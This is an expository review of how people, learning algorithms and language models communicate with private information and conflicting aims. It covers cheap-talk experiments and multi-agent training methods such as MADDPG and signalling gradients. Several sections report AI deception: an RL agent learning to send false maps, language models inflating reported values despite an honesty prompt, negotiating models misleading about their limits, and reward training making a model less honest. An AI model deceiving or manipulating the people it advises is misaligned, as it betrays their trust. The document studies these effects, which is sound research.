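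## How people, learning algorithms and language models report in practice

The theory predicts how senders will report if both sides work out their best responses. In experiments with biased senders, people revealed more information than the theory allows, simple learning algorithms revealed roughly as much as it predicts, and language models revealed almost everything, though the numbers they gave were usually false.

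### People in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had people play a game in which the state was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender saw the state and sent a message naming one or more of these numbers. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted the action to match the state, while the sender wanted it to exceed the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the session.

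One measure of communication is the correlation between states and actions, which is 1 if the action always matches the state and 0 if the receiver learns nothing. In the most informative equilibrium, the correlation is 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0 for the four biases, from smallest to largest. The observed correlation also fell as the bias grew, but it was still significantly positive at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium.

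The messages sent at that bias suggest why. When senders said "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in another 29%. A sender who sees 1 wants an action of 5, so the senders who saw 1 apparently named the action they wanted, while those who saw 5 told the truth. The average state behind the message was 3.25, whereas under babbling it would have been 5. A receiver who knew these frequencies would have done best to choose 3.

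Cai and Wang explain this by sorting people by how many steps ahead they think. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. At the next step, senders name the action they want, and receivers subtract the bias from what they hear. In theory, this escalation continues and rules out full revelation, but most people stop after a few steps. About 75% of participants fitted one of these types. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among people in Taiwan.

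The extra information didn't make people much better off. Average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium, probably because gains in some pairs offset losses in others, such as those where a trusting receiver met an exaggerating sender. Receivers also didn't fully correct for the senders' bias. In any equilibrium, the average action should be the same as if the sender had said nothing, but *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalysed Cai and Wang's experiment and found that senders shifted the average action in every version.

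People may exaggerate only because experimenters ask them for a number, which makes it awkward to be vague. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action 40 or 80 higher than the state. Some senders chose a number on a slider, and others typed whatever they liked.

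Typing made the overcommunication stronger. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with typed messages and 0.47 with numbers. Receivers missed the state by 39.0 on average with typed messages and by 43.6 with numbers. In the most informative equilibrium, the average miss would be about 41 at the smaller bias and 50 at the larger one, or about 46 overall, so the receivers' advantage over equilibrium was modest. Senders got most of the benefit from typed messages. (Everybody played 15 rounds with the larger bias before 15 with the smaller one, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of the bias from that of practice.)

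It isn't clear whether overcommunication fades with experience. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. But in an experiment with two competing senders whose preferences were private, Minozzi and Woon (2016) found that exaggeration increased over time until communication broke down.

### Algorithms that learn from their own rewards

Condorelli and Furlan gave two simple learning programs far more practice. Their game is a coarse version of the uniform-quadratic example, with six states (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), six messages and eleven actions. The sender's program keeps an estimate of how well each message has worked in each state, and the receiver's does the same for each action after each message. Both usually choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try others, less often over time. This is independent learning, since neither program has access to the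 other's observations, rewards or policy.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. The programs typically settled in fewer than a million rounds, and at most levels of bias they reached an exact equilibrium. At the other levels, neither program could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour alone.

The researchers measured communication by the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes, which specialists call normalised mutual information. It is 1 if the message identifies the state and 0 if the sender babbles. Informativeness fell steadily as the bias rose:

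- **Below 0.1**, complete honesty is an equilibrium, because the smallest possible exaggeration is 0.2. But the programs reached it only when the bias was close to zero.
- **From 0.1 to 0.3**, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. They switched to the lower one where the sender was nearly indifferent between the two.
- **Above 0.3**, babbling is the only equilibrium.

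Programs that explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium. Extra messages made little difference, because the sender learned not to use them. In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than under babbling and the sender did better, so learning doesn't always protect a receiver from manipulation.

Cai and Wang found that people overcommunicate. Condorelli and Furlan cite them for the opposite claim, that people slightly undercommunicate, and use it to argue that simulated learning algorithms match human behaviour better than equilibrium theory does. The simulations are better evidence of what happens when both sides adapt for a very long time than of how people communicate.

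In an earlier experiment, only the sender adapted. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a team of agents to share information on a grid. In two tasks, six agents had to cover new ground as quickly as possible. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. They then replaced one agent with a newcomer that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team kept its old policy.

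| Task | Newcomer's reward without messages | With messages | With messages, after the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering one side of the grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

In the first task, the newcomer's messages helped cut its teammates' average reward from 67.1 to 45.6. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's view from its message. This network recovered accurate maps from the teammates' messages and false ones from the newcomer's. The newcomer had learned to deceive, without being programmed to, because it competed with the others for the same reward. In a test without such competition, its messages made no difference.

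The teammates were easy to mislead because they had learned to read messages when every sender was on their side. After they retrained, their reward in the first task recovered to 60.8 and the newcomer lost its advantage. The experiment therefore shows how much a sender can gain from receivers that don't adjust, not that learning always destroys communication between agents with different aims. Condorelli and Furlan describe earlier results for such agents as mostly negative, with one important exception. In 2021, Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that neural networks playing a version of the adviser game on a circle could learn to communicate despite a bias.

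### Language models as biased advisers

Language models usually have tendencies from earlier training, so their reports in a game needn't resemble those of agents that learned by playing it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the biased adviser. Four were older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The study made 39,569 calls to these models.

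Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, with an instruction to write one short message to the receiver. The main tests used the same 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. A program played the receiver and estimated the state from each message. It first received other messages that the same model had sent under the same conditions, so its estimates in effect took the sender's habits into account.

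The table compares normalised mutual information in the most informative equilibrium with the models' average. The average leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its answers.

| Bias b | Equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Informativeness fell as the bias grew, but far less than in equilibrium. The models reported single numbers, not intervals, and these mostly equaled the state plus their bias b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the exact state. If they had always added exactly b, informativeness would have stayed close to 1, so their reports must have become less regular at larger biases.

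### False numbers that a receiver can still use

With a bias of 0.12, a model given the value 0.37 typically reports 0.49. As with the sender who always adds 0.1, the report is false if taken literally, but a receiver who knows the model exaggerates this way can subtract the 0.12. The model's loss is then b², or 0.0144, the same as if it had reported the true value.

A receiver who doesn't know about the bias chooses 0.49, the model's favourite action, and loses 0.0144. The receiver would lose more, 0.035, in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, so at this bias the model's precise report helps even a gullible receiver. But the loss grows with the square of the bias, and above a bias of about 0.29, a receiver who believes such reports does worse than one who ignores them.

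The models' numbers may not have been claims about the state. Most answers were bare numbers, and the prompt didn't specify what a number in the message would stand for. "0.49" could also be a recommended action, in which case it accurately reflects the sender's preference. Having the model complete the sentence "The state is …" would separate the two readings. The effect on a receiver who takes the number to be the state is the same under both.

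### Prompts, hints and a decoding error

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried three prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that said accurate and honest communication was important. The choice between the last two had a negligible effect on how much the messages revealed. The models added the bias to nearly all their reports at b = 0.01, so the appeal to honesty evidently didn't stop them from doing so.

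A hint about the theory had more effect. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the reasoning models often stated a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and the other two reasoning models in 20% to 64%. The older models almost never did.

The reasoning models may have recalled the equilibrium rather than worked it out, because the formula for the intervals is standard and may well have been in their training data. To check this, the researchers gave the models a false hint that overstated the number of intervals by two, which makes an equilibrium impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 instead tended to send labels such as "Interval 9", which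 fitted the false number.

The correct hint also made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The receiver program had learned to interpret each model's messages, so it would have corrected for any regular exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender with b = 0.12 loses 0.014 on average if it reveals the state and 0.050 if it reports only which equilibrium interval contains it. So a model that didn't play the equilibrium wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

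The study's first analysis missed most of this. The receiver program read only the first number in each message, which worked while the messages were plain numbers. After the hint, some messages said "Interval 7" and others said "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The program read these as 7 and 0.51, as if they were points on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an informativeness of 0.17. When the researchers had it decode each kind of message separately, it found six intervals and an informativeness of 0.54.

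They also found that their method for counting intervals could never return more than two. To avoid depending on any decoder, they searched every message for a stated interval and compared it with the theory. The percentages for the hints come from that search, so they are more trustworthy than the interval counts.

### Bargaining with private information

Bargaining agents have a more obvious reason to hide what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model play a buyer and a seller of cheap goods such as rice or soap. Each had a limit price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

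The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 80 trials for each arrangement of information. In some trials, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only the range that its opponent's limit fell in. Another model then rated the informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), with 1 meaning "misleading but technically true". The average ratings were between 1.01 and 1.26. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

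The uninformed agents were only mildly sceptical but still took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. Standard theory predicts that the informed side should get most of the gains. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond its opponent's true limit, because it didn't know what that limit was. The informed agents opened less aggressively, conceded more, and gave misleading accounts of their limits but didn't profit from doing so.

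The absolute scores depend on the choice of judge, though a second judge ranked the experiments almost identically. The buyer's limit was also always above the seller's, so a trade was always worthwhile. This removes one of the hardest problems in this kind of bargaining, that exaggeration can prevent a trade both sides want.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss, even though it knew its own cost or value. It did so in 8 of 90 negotiations when the agents had the least information, in 5 of 90 when they had coarse information, and never when they had full information. A safeguard blocked all 13 deals. One negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 also included a false claim about costs.

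Talk can also help language models coordinate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models exchanged one-sentence messages before each round of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. On average, the messages cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 64% to 19%, and both agents chose the cooperative action more often. Neither agent had private information about the game, so the messages concerned intentions, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether models report private facts honestly.

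### Why the models add their bias

A habit of honesty can't fully explain the results of the adviser game. An honest model would report 0.37 when the state is 0.37, whatever its bias, but the models did this only when they had no bias. A mild dislike of lying, as in Kartik's model of lying costs, could produce inflated reports from which the receiver can still infer the state, but it would be a coincidence if the inflation were always close to the bias b.

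Thinking one step ahead fits the models' reports better. If the receiver will believe the report, the best report is exactly the state plus b, which is how the second type of sender in Cai and Wang's experiment behaves. The models apparently didn't take the next step of accounting for the receiver's response to the exaggeration, though they may have been able to. In a separate test, the reasoning models correctly named both sides' ideal actions 41 times out of 45, and the older models 39 times out of 60. The prompt didn't specify whether the receiver would believe the message or correct for it, and a second step of reasoning would have gained the models nothing against the receiver they faced.

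Prompt wording may matter more than the small difference between the honesty and payoff prompts suggests. All three prompts gave the model the state, the bias and a formula combining them, so the sum was an obvious number to send. GPT-5.5 revealed nearly everything as an adviser, but in the bargaining experiment, where it had a role to play, several rounds of conversation and a price to defend, its average honesty scores as the informed agent were only 1.13 and 1.26. Although the two studies measure different things, the contrast is a good reason not to treat honesty as a fixed trait of a model.

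### What training for reward might change

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to maximise its profit from bargaining. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the seller became aggressive and took more of the gains rather than splitting them evenly. The two agents earned less in total than before training.

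Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a sender model with 3 billion parameters to change a receiver model's opinion on a seven-point scale. The receiver was not trained, and the sender's reward depended on the receiver's final opinion, with nothing added for accuracy. Training raised the average shift in the sender's favour over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, achieved a shift of 1.27 points without this training.

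The trained sender also did better against two receivers that weren't used in its training, so it hadn't only found a weakness in one model. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver by 0.23 points on average and another by 1.48, so such scores measure how easily the receiver is persuaded as well as how well the sender argues. The study takes its framework from Bayesian persuasion, which guarantees that a rational receiver won't end up worse off. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the study's senders don't commit to a reporting rule.

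None of these experiments trained a language model in the adviser game itself. The effect of such training probably depends on whether the receiver learns too. If the receiver always believes the report, adding exactly b is already the best policy, so training would only make the models do more consistently what they already tend to do. If the receiver learned to subtract the bias, training would push the sender to exaggerate further, and the old correction would stop working. Condorelli and Furlan's learners, which kept adjusting to each other, ended up with coarse messages close to those in the theory. A receiver who corrects for a model's bias based on its past reports should therefore recheck the correction after any further training that rewards the model for influencing the receiver's decision in its favor.

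## What centralised training lets each agent see

A receiver that corrects for a sender's habits has to start again whenever the sender changes them. If both agents are learning, the sender may change them after every update. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because each agent's environment includes the other agent and so keeps changing.

The letter game shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction w of the weak ones. A recruiter who hires a recommended student then earns, on average,

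(1 − 2w)/(1 + 2w)

This is 1 when w is 0, 1/3 when w is 1/4, and −1/3 when w is 1. The recruiter reads the same letter and takes the same action each time, but its average reward changes from a gain to a loss for a reason that isn't in its own data. Its old experience becomes misleading, which is a problem because many learning algorithms depend on reusing old experience.

The problem goes away if the recruiter's learning process also has each student's true quality. Hiring a strong student always earns 1 and hiring a weak one always loses 1, whatever the professor's policy. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, state the general version. Given the current state and everyone's actions, the odds of each next state stay the same even while the agents' policies change:

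P(next state | state, all actions, old policies) = P(next state | state, all actions, new policies)

The state matters here as much as the actions. The professor's only action is the letter, which the recruiter already sees. But the kind of student behind the letter keeps changing, so the recruiter's learning process also needs the professor's observation.

### Training together, acting apart

Developers often give this extra information to a critic, which learns to estimate future reward and helps improve the policy during training. The policy, called the actor, takes only the agent's own observations as input. After training, developers discard the critic and keep the actor.

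This is the usual form of centralised training with decentralised execution. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) says that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined the term. He uses it to cover any information or coordination available during learning but not afterwards. The idea comes from research on teams, going back to the 1950s, in which a planner worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where one program already holds every agent's data.

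Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with it:

- **Central control** lets every agent's action depend on every agent's observations, during use as well as training. One program would see the student's quality and decide whether to hire, so nobody would need a letter. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 between them.
- **Independent learning**, which Condorelli and Furlan's programs used, keeps each agent to its own data. The recruiter learns from the letters it reads and the people it hires.
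- **Shared policies** let several agents run the same network and learn from their pooled experience. Amato counts this as a kind of centralised training, because the agents have to share the network while they learn. It suits a fleet of similar robots better than a professor and a recruiter. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, note that it may require the agents to be alike.

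Centralised training also needs a training phase separate from use, so agents that only start learning once they meet in the real world can't use it.

### MADDPG: one critic for each agent

Lowe and colleagues called their method multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. According to Amato, few researchers still use it, because newer methods often perform better, but its centralised critic has been widely adopted. MADDPG is a useful example here because it trains a separate critic for each agent on that agent's own reward, so the agents can have conflicting aims. Many later methods are for teams with one shared reward, where a single critic is enough.

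Let o_k be agent k's observation, a_k its action and μ_k its policy. Let x be all agents' observations together, and let Q_i be agent i's critic. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise so that it tries new things.
2. The program stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards, along with the observations that followed.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps. For each one, it runs every agent's policy on that agent's next observation to get the next actions a′_1, …, a′_N.
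4. It computes a target for agent i's critic:

   y = r_i + γ × Q_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N)

   Here r_i is agent i's reward, x′ is everyone's next observations, and γ is the weight on future rewards (0.95 in the experiments). It then adjusts the critic to reduce the average of [Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) − y]².
5. It adjusts agent i's policy in the direction

   average of ∇μ_i(o_i) × ∇Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which measures how a small change in one quantity affects another. ∇μ_i measures how the policy's parameters affect agent i's action, and ∇Q_i measures how that action affects the critic's estimate.

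(In steps 3 and 4, the program uses slowly updated copies of the policies and the critic, which makes the targets steadier.)

Other agents' observations enter through x and x′, and their past actions are inputs to the critic. Their policies are used only in step 3, to compute the actions they would take next. Agent i's critic doesn't use any other agent's reward, and no gradient passes through another agent's policy.

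Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on a speaker and a listener with the same goal. The speaker saw the colour of the correct landmark but couldn't move. The listener could move and saw three coloured landmarks, but didn't know which was correct. The speaker only had to name the colour it saw, yet several standard methods without a centralised critic failed. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and went to the middle of the three landmarks, so the pair ended up babbling despite having no conflict of interest. With MADDPG, the listener reached the correct landmark 84% of the time.

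Lowe and colleagues suspect that the standard methods failed because the speaker got inconsistent feedback. If the speaker names the right colour while the listener is still moving at random, the speaker loses reward for a correct message. A centralised critic can attribute the loss to the listener's movement.

The same training can also teach agents to hide information. In another task, a team knew which of several landmarks was the target, and an adversary had to work it out from the team's movements. With two landmarks, agents trained with MADDPG covered both about 94% of the time, so that their positions didn't reveal the target. An adversary that also trains with MADDPG has a critic that takes the team's observations as input, but after training it has to infer the target from the team's movements.

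### Steadier estimates, noisier updates

A better-informed critic doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Suppose the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones. A critic given each student's quality values a hire at +1 for half of the recommended students and −1 for the other half. The recruiter's policy depends only on the letter, so these values average to 0. A critic given only the letter would estimate 0 every time. Both critics push the policy in the same direction on average, but the better-informed one adds more noise. It is more useful when the professor changes the rule, because its values stay correct while the estimate of 0 becomes outdated.

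*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice between the two kinds of critic as a trade-off between bias in the critic's estimates and variance in the policy updates, and suggests that neither kind will perform better everywhere. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lyu, Baisero and colleagues proved that, for teams with a shared reward, both kinds give the same expected update if they use the agents' full histories. A centralised critic alone therefore can't fix the coordination failures of separate learners. The researchers also found no large difference in performance on most of the benchmarks they tried.

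They also found that a critic can misjudge the value of gathering information if it is given the true state instead of what the agents have seen. For example, a recruiter may be able to interview a student before deciding. The student's quality is the same before and after the interview, so a critic that takes only the quality as input assigns both situations the same value, even though the recruiter knows more after the interview. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the history.

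### Guessing the other agents' policies

Lowe and colleagues call knowing the other agents' observations and policies "not a particularly restrictive assumption" for training in simulation. They also offer a way to do without the policies. Agent i builds its own model of agent j's policy by adjusting it to reduce

−average of [log μ̂(a_j | o_j) + λ × H]

Here μ̂(a_j | o_j) is the probability the model gives the action agent j took, and H measures how random the model's predictions are. The small weight λ (0.001 in the experiment) keeps the model from becoming overconfident. The program uses the model's predictions in step 3 instead of agent j's real policy.

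In the speaker and listener task, a pair trained with models of each other's policies succeeded as often as a pair trained with the true policies and learned almost as fast, although the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate.

But the formula contains o_j, agent j's private observation. To fit such a model of the professor, the recruiter would need a record of which students were strong and which students the professor recommended. The centralised critic still takes every agent's observations as input. The method therefore no longer needs the other agent's policy, but it still needs that agent's observations, which are what the receiver in a sender-receiver game is trying to find out.

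*Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (Walden, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent extension, has a similar limit. It trains a network to infer what other agents have just done from two successive observations by a single agent. This helped predators learn faster in a chase between predators and prey. However, the network was trained beforehand on simulated games, and each critic still had the joint state and all the actions. A professor's private opinion of a student, unlike movement on a shared map, may also leave no visible trace from which to infer it.

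### Training a sender to persuade

Lin and colleagues designed their method for a sender and receiver with different interests. They call their repeated version of the sender-receiver game a Markov signalling game. At each step, the sender sees the state s, knows the receiver's observation o, and sends a message σ with probability φ(σ | s, o). The receiver then takes an action a with probability π(a | o, σ).

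As in the basic game, the message affects the rewards only through the action. Given the state s and the action a, the sender's expected return, W_S(s, a), therefore doesn't depend on the message. A critic that takes the state and action as inputs can't distinguish a useful message from a useless one unless the sender's learning process also accounts for how the receiver responds to messages.

The signalling gradient does this by changing the sender's policy in the direction

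average of W_S(s, a) × [∇log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇log π(a | o, σ)]

The term with φ is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes messages more likely if good results tended to follow them. The term with π measures how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's choice. Computing it requires tracing the message's effect through the receiver's network. A message that is either 0 or 1 can't change slightly, so training uses a smoothed version of the random choice between the two.

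The ordinary policy gradient seems to be unbiased when the receiver's policy is fixed, although Lin and colleagues argue that it is biased because it leaves out the receiver's response. Suppose the recruiter hires with probability h₁ after a 1 and h₀ after a 0. If the professor sends 1 slightly more often for weak students, the professor's average payoff rises at the rate 2/3 × (h₁ − h₀). The ordinary gradient gives exactly this rate, because the professor's rewards already reflect the recruiter's response. The extra term may still help in practice, since it carries information about messages the sender didn't send.

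#### Keeping the receiver's attention

A sender that only pursues its own reward may teach the receiver to ignore it. Lin and colleagues therefore add a version of the obedience constraint that doesn't require messages to name an action. For every message σ and every alternative σ′,

sum over s of d(s) × φ(σ | s, o) × sum over a of [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] × W_R(s, a) ≥ 0

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs, and W_R(s, a) is the receiver's expected return. In words, when the sender sends σ, the receiver must do at least as well with its usual response to σ as it would with its response to σ′. The program subtracts a penalty from the sender's objective whenever this condition fails.

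If the recruiter in the letter game hires only after a 1, this gives the same limit as ordinary Bayesian persuasion. A professor who sends 1 for every strong student can send it for at most half of the weak ones.

The sender's learning process needs an estimate of W_R to apply the constraint, so the program trains an extra critic on the receiver's rewards. The learning process also needs the receiver's probabilities for messages that the sender didn't send.

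The constraint doesn't rule out babbling. If the recruiter responds to both signals in the same way, the difference inside the brackets is zero and any reporting rule satisfies it. Lin and colleagues suggest requiring the left-hand side to exceed a small positive margin, so that the recruiter gains something by listening. They measured honesty as the difference between the probability of sending 1 for a strong student and the probability of sending 1 for a weak one. Honesty rose with the margin and with the weight on the penalty before levelling off at a high value. The designer therefore largely decides how honest the professor becomes, and a designer who works for the professor has little reason to ask for more honesty than is needed to keep the recruiter listening.

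#### Three outcomes in the letter game

Lin and colleagues compared five ways of training the professor, with at least 15 random starting points for each. One was DIAL, a 2016 method for cooperating agents in which the receiver's learning process passes gradients back to the sender. The recruiter learned from its own rewards in the usual way. The payoffs in the table are the theoretical values for each outcome.

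| How the professor learns | Outcome | Professor's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with obedience constraint | Best for the professor | Almost 2/3 | Just above 0 |
| Signalling gradient with obedience constraint | Best for the professor | Almost 2/3 | Just above 0 |

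The two methods without a constraint reached the outcome that cheap-talk theory predicts for this game. The signalling gradient gave the professor's learning process access to the recruiter's network, but this didn't help either agent. Adding the constraint did help, and it worked equally well with the ordinary gradient.

DIAL trains the professor to help the recruiter predict the recruiter's own rewards, and doesn't use the professor's reward. This amounts to replacing the professor with one who shares the recruiter's aims, so DIAL's honest letters are not evidence that a self-interested professor can learn to be honest.

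The letter game has no sequence of connected decisions, so Lin and colleagues also built a task called Reaching Goals. A receiver moves around a grid of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 squares that always contains one red apple and one green apple. The sender earns a reward when the receiver reaches the red apple, and the receiver earns one when it reaches the green apple. After each of the 50 steps in an episode, each agent also loses some reward according to how far the receiver is from that agent's apple. The receiver sees only its own position. The sender sees everything but can only send messages, each a simple map.

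Lin and colleagues report that the signalling gradient was essential for good results here, unlike in the letter game. In further tests on the smaller grid, they let the receiver see nothing, only its own position, or both its own position and the green apple. The sender earned less as the receiver saw more, in line with the theory that a better-informed receiver is harder to exploit.

### What each method needs from the other agent

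The table lists what a learning agent gets from the other agent during training, beyond any messages it would receive anyway. For DIAL and the methods of Lin and colleagues, the learner is the sender. "Policy outputs" means the learner can check what the other agent would do in a given situation, and "gradients" means it can trace how a small change would affect the calculations in the other agent's network.

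| Method | Observations | Actions | Policy outputs | Gradients | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | No | No | No | No | No |
| MADDPG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MADDPG with inferred policies | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DIAL | No | No | No | Yes | Only through the gradients |
| Signalling gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy gradient with obedience constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
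| Signalling gradient with obedience constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the letter game, the recruiter observes only the letter, so the professor's side needs less information than the table suggests.

On the grid, Sreenivas and Larson's sender knows the receiver's rewards but doesn't look inside the receiver's network. They chose this setup to remove part of the sender's learning problem and focus on the conflict over information.

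### The secret that training gives away

When the recruiter's critic takes the professor's observations as input, it receives the fact that the letters are supposed to convey. The signals, contracts and comparisons discussed earlier are all ways to get that fact from a professor who might prefer to hide it. Centralised training starts with a complete and accurate record of it for every training example, including students the recruiter turned down and would normally never learn about. This assumes that the problem of honest reporting has already been solved for the training data.

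In the method of Lin and colleagues, information flows mainly the other way. The recruiter is an ordinary learner who never sees a student's quality, even in training, but the professor's learning process has access to the recruiter's policy and rewards. This lets the professor work out how many weak students the recruiter will tolerate, much as a seller might learn the most a buyer would pay. Estimating W_R also requires matching the professor's knowledge of each student with the recruiter's reward for hiring that student, and neither side would normally have both.

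The conflict of interest remains after the access ends with training. Suppose the recruiter trains with a perfect critic while the professor recommends everyone. The critic correctly values a hire at +1 for a third of the students and −1 for the rest. The recruiter can't tell them apart once deployed, so it learns to hire nobody. Knowing the truth about past students helps the recruiter judge what a letter is worth, but doesn't give the professor a reason to write better ones.

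To change what the professor writes, the designer has to change the professor's reward. DIAL uses the recruiter's reward, the obedience constraint adds a penalty, and Truthful Self-Play adds a reward for informative messages. Centralised access can make such a reward possible to compute, but a designer with that access could still leave the professor's aims unchanged.

Lin and colleagues say that learning removes the need to assume that the sender commits to a reporting rule, but their penalty serves much the same purpose as that assumption. When the professor recommends half of the weak students and the recruiter follows the recommendations, the professor would still gain by recommending more weak students, and only the penalty stops this during training. After training, the professor keeps to the rule because its policy no longer changes. If its owner resumed training on the professor's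 own reward without the penalty, the professor would recommend more weak students, and a recruiter who was still learning would eventually stop hiring the recommended students.

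## When centralised training is realistic

Lowe and colleagues defend centralised training on the ground that a simulation already holds every agent's data. Lin and colleagues make the same argument and add that the receiver in training is only a stand-in. They argue that a trained sender has found an equilibrium that no longer depends on a specific receiver, so it should be able to persuade any rational, self-interested one.

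This is a good defence of research in simulation. Anyone who wants to use the trained agents in the real world relies on some further premises:

- One party controls all the learners during training.
- The simulator gives the agents the observations and rewards they would really have.
- The partners in training behave like the partners the agents will meet later.
- The owners of different agents agree to share what the method needs.
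- What they share is true.

A developer who simulates every agent needs only the first three. Separate owners who train their agents together also need the last two, because no single party controls everything.

### Simulating everybody

Researchers who model a market control all the learners. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), for example, simulates the power sector under the European Union's carbon market and gives its critic the observations of every simulated agent. This reveals no company's secrets, because the observations all come from the researchers' model.

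The rewards are harder to get right. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) notes that a developer can set the rewards of self-driving vehicles but not those of the people who use them.

A wrong guess about the other side's aims can make the training results too optimistic. Suppose a developer trains a receiver with a simulated adviser whose bias is 0.1, and the two reach the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The adviser says "low" for states below 0.3, the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and its average loss is 0.031. If the real adviser has a bias of 0.2, it says "low" only for states below 0.2. The receiver's average loss is then 0.046, about 50% higher than in training.

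### Meeting a different partner

Different runs of the letter experiment produced opposite codes, which is a reason to doubt that just any rational receiver can replace the stand-in. Suppose a professor who learned to send 1 for a strong student meets a recruiter who learned that 0 means strong. The professor sends 1 for every strong student and half of the weak ones. The recruiter hires after a 0, so it hires only the other half of the weak students, a third of all students. The professor's average payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the recruiter's falls from 0 to −1/3.

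A recruiter who kept learning would eventually notice. Until then, being rational doesn't help, because the recruiter doesn't know this professor's code. This is less of a problem for agents that communicate in ordinary language, because they start with roughly the same meanings, but they can still differ in how much they exaggerate.

Lowe and colleagues had a similar concern about competing agents, which may learn strategies that work only against the opponents they trained with. They therefore train several versions of each agent's policy and pick one at random for each episode, which makes an agent less dependent on how one opponent behaves. However, the same developer produces all the versions by the same method, so a rival developer's agent may not resemble any of them.

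### Why an owner might refuse

In the letter game, the recruiter's employer has little to gain from joint training, which would require handing over its agent's policy and rewards. Even with the obedience constraint that Lin and colleagues use, the recruiter gets only slightly more than the 0 it gets from babbling.

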